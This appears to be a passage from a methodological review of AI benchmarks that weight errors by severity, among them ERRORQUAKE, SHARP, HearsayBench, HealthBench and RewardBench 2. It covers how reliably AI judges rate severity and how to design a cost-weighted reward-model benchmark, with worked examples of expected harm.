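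The slopes are less reliable than these figures suggest. Wang fits each model's slope only to errors above a cut-off chosen separately for that model. On the AI judges' ratings, the cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes cover different ranges of the scale. With a common cut-off of 3, only two pairs of models had clearly different slopes. Counting the errors rated 3 or higher is more convincing, and showed significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The count supports the main claim, that models with similar error rates can differ in how many serious errors they make, without relying on the earthquake formula.

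Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports that some of them failed. One check was whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of serious errors on hard ones. The correlation was 0.44, below the required 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and most of the predictions were too low. The ranking of models by slope also changed substantially when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.16. A benchmark with a few broad severity classes should therefore report the number of errors in each class and avoid fitting a curve to them.

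The rating scale measures how false an answer is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. A fabricated detail about a medieval battle can get a 4, while a small dosing error might get a 1.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranks models by CVaR, here the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. Three AI judges rated the responses of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The results only partly support the paper's claim that average scores conceal large differences in the tail. Ranking the models by average risk instead of CVaR changes only the order of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which swap places. Average risk also varies more between models in relative terms, by a factor of about 14 compared with 5 for CVaR.

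The small difference between the rankings is not surprising, because all the prompts concerned sensitive subjects and so even the average covered fairly high-stakes cases. Choosing those prompts may already have given such cases most of the extra weight that CVaR was meant to add.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) reports harm separately from overall quality. The benchmark contains 400 requests for help from people whose options are limited in ways they don't spell out, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. An AI judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it understands the situation, suggests steps the person can take, has a suitable tone and is honest about what it doesn't know. Two further scores measure the risk of physical and social harm from following the advice, with higher scores meaning safer advice. The overall score excludes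 these two, and the paper's stated reason is that they do not track overall quality.

Across all 15 models, the published averages for safety and overall quality correlate at about 0.95, mainly because the weakest models do badly on both. Among the eight best models, though, overall scores range from 3.44 to 4.39 while safety scores stay between 2.80 and 3.08. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher overall score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.99 against 3.44), but its advice is slightly less safe (2.86 against 2.95). A developer choosing between them would miss the difference in safety if the benchmark reported only a single number.

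HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, accounts for the severity of errors in its scores. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for dangerous behaviour. If a conversation has three positive criteria worth 10 points each, a response that meets all three but makes an error worth −10 still scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), every conversation has equal weight in the overall average, so one in which an error would have killed someone counts no more than one about a mild cold.

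Criteria written for a specific case are much better at catching dangerous mistakes than general ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied both kinds to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. By a general criterion, 93.4% of the summaries contained no factual errors. But where physicians had named a particular, potentially harmful mistake in advance, the summary contained that mistake in one case in five.

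HealthBench also has a worst-of-k score, which uses the worst of k responses to each conversation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than average performance. This kind of score is good at revealing unreliable behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 responses will be dangerous. But if it gives one only once in 10,000 responses, the chance is 0.16%, so the score would hardly change.

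One objection to all point systems is that somebody has to choose the points. *GAPS* (2025) argues that physicians set HealthBench's weights without a transparent rationale, and it derives its own criteria from medical guidelines. Guidelines can establish which answer is right, but they seldom specify how many minor omissions are as bad as one fatal error. Designers also tend to choose modest ratios between the penalties for serious and minor errors. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for poor formatting. At that ratio, model B would still beat model A in the running example, where A wins only if the ratio exceeds about 200.

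### Can AI judges rate severity?

A large benchmark needs many severity ratings, and AI judges are the cheapest source. But the evidence suggests they are better at comparing models over thousands of answers than at rating a single error.

In ERRORQUAKE, AI and human ratings ranked 15 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. On individual answers, agreement between two AI judges was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for individual human raters. Averaging raised these figures to 0.55 for two AI judges and 0.85 for three people. An audit found that about a third of the answers AI judges rated 2, a moderate error, deserved a lower rating, while people overrated 14% at that level. Random mistakes of this kind largely average out over a big sample, but a few hundred comparisons in a critical class are too few to rely on that.

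*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of image descriptions that each contained one deliberate error. The 25 participants considered a wrong gender the worst error, followed by a wrong clothing colour, a wrong age and a wrong type of clothing. Most of the AI models agreed about gender but were much more lenient about colour. Only one of the four, Doubao, reproduced the human order, and it separated the types of error less clearly. The models are now old and the errors trivial, so the study is weak evidence about how a current model would rate medical mistakes. Human ratings may also be unreliable, because the participants' order differed from the one in an earlier study with a similar design.

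AI judges do better when they have information the model under test lacks. HearsayBench gives its judge the person's hidden circumstances when it rates harm. On a sample of replies, the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of people from the regions concerned (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For reward models, a developer could have an expert write down what makes one of the two responses dangerous, then have the judge check only whether that danger is present.

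### Designing a cost-weighted benchmark

These results suggest a benchmark that sorts comparisons into severity classes, tests far more critical ones than chance would supply, and then corrects for how often each class occurs in real use. The estimate is

expected harm = sum over classes of (share of real comparisons × cost of an error × error rate in the class)

Suppose a developer tests the models in the running example on 2,000 routine and 300 critical comparisons. Model A gets 40 routine comparisons wrong and no critical ones. Model B gets 20 routine and 150 critical comparisons wrong. Using the true share of each type and the true harm per error, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.02 for A and 5.01 for B, the same values as for the full million comparisons.

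The severity class has to describe the pair of responses as well as the prompt. Recording the harm of whichever response the reward model ranks first would be better still. If four responses would cause 0, 1, 1 and 100,000 units of harm, choosing the last lowers ranking accuracy no more than choosing the second. The responses should also come from the policy the developer plans to train, because scores on other responses predicted the results of training poorly.

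How many comparisons should each class get? For a fixed total, the estimate of expected harm is most precise when the number in each class is proportional to

share × cost × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the error rate in the class. With an error rate of 2% on routine comparisons and 1% on critical ones, 88% of the test should consist of critical comparisons, even though they make up 0.01% of real use.

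Most of the uncertainty also comes from the critical class. By the 3/n rule, 300 critical comparisons without an error still allow an error rate of about 1%. For model A, this would add 0.10 to an expected harm of 0.02. The test still shows that A is safer than B, whose expected harm is at least 4.4 even with generous allowance for chance. But it might not separate A from a model closer to it in expected harm, such as a model C that gets 1% of routine comparisons and 0.5% of critical ones wrong. C does three times as much harm as A, but it has a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 critical comparisons. It would then probably look better than A, because it makes fewer routine errors. To keep the possible harm from undetected critical errors below A's routine harm of 0.02, the developer would need about 1,500 critical comparisons without an error.

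The ranking also depends on how much harm we assume a critical error does. The table shows total harm over a million comparisons if a routine error does 1 unit of harm.

| Cost of a critical error | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19,998 | 14,999 | 10,049 | C, B, A |
| 1,000 | 19,998 | 59,999 | 10,499 | C, A, B |
| 100,000 | 19,998 | 5,009,999 | 59,999 | A, C, B |

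A benchmark should therefore publish the error rates for each class along with any overall score, so that readers who disagree about the costs can apply their own. They can also find the cost ratio at which two models tie by dividing the difference in routine errors by the difference in critical errors. A and C tie when a critical error costs about 20,000 times as much as a routine one.

RewardBench 2 publishes separate scores for its six domains, so readers can already give more weight to the domains where mistakes are more serious. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher overall score than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, 79.5 to 75.3, but it gets 11.9% of the safety prompts wrong, compared with 3.1% for the Skywork model. If safety has more than about four times the weight of each other domain, the Skywork model scores higher.

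A cost-weighted score is very sensitive to labeling mistakes in the critical class. If 3 of the 300 critical labels are wrong, a perfect reward model appears to have a 1% error rate and an expected harm of 0.10, five times that of model A. Several experts should therefore check each critical label. A developer who can't find 300 critical comparisons in real use has to write some, and if these are harder or easier than the real ones, the measured error rate won't match the rate in real use. If critical comparisons turn out to be twice as common as the developer thought, the expected harm from critical errors is also twice the developer's estimate.

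The hardest problem is still the critical comparisons that nobody has recognised. Suppose experts carefully reread all 2,000 routine comparisons in the test and find none that are critical. By the same 3/n rule, up to 0.15% of routine comparisons could still be critical. That is about 1,500 in a million, or 15 times as many as the 100 that the developer knows about.
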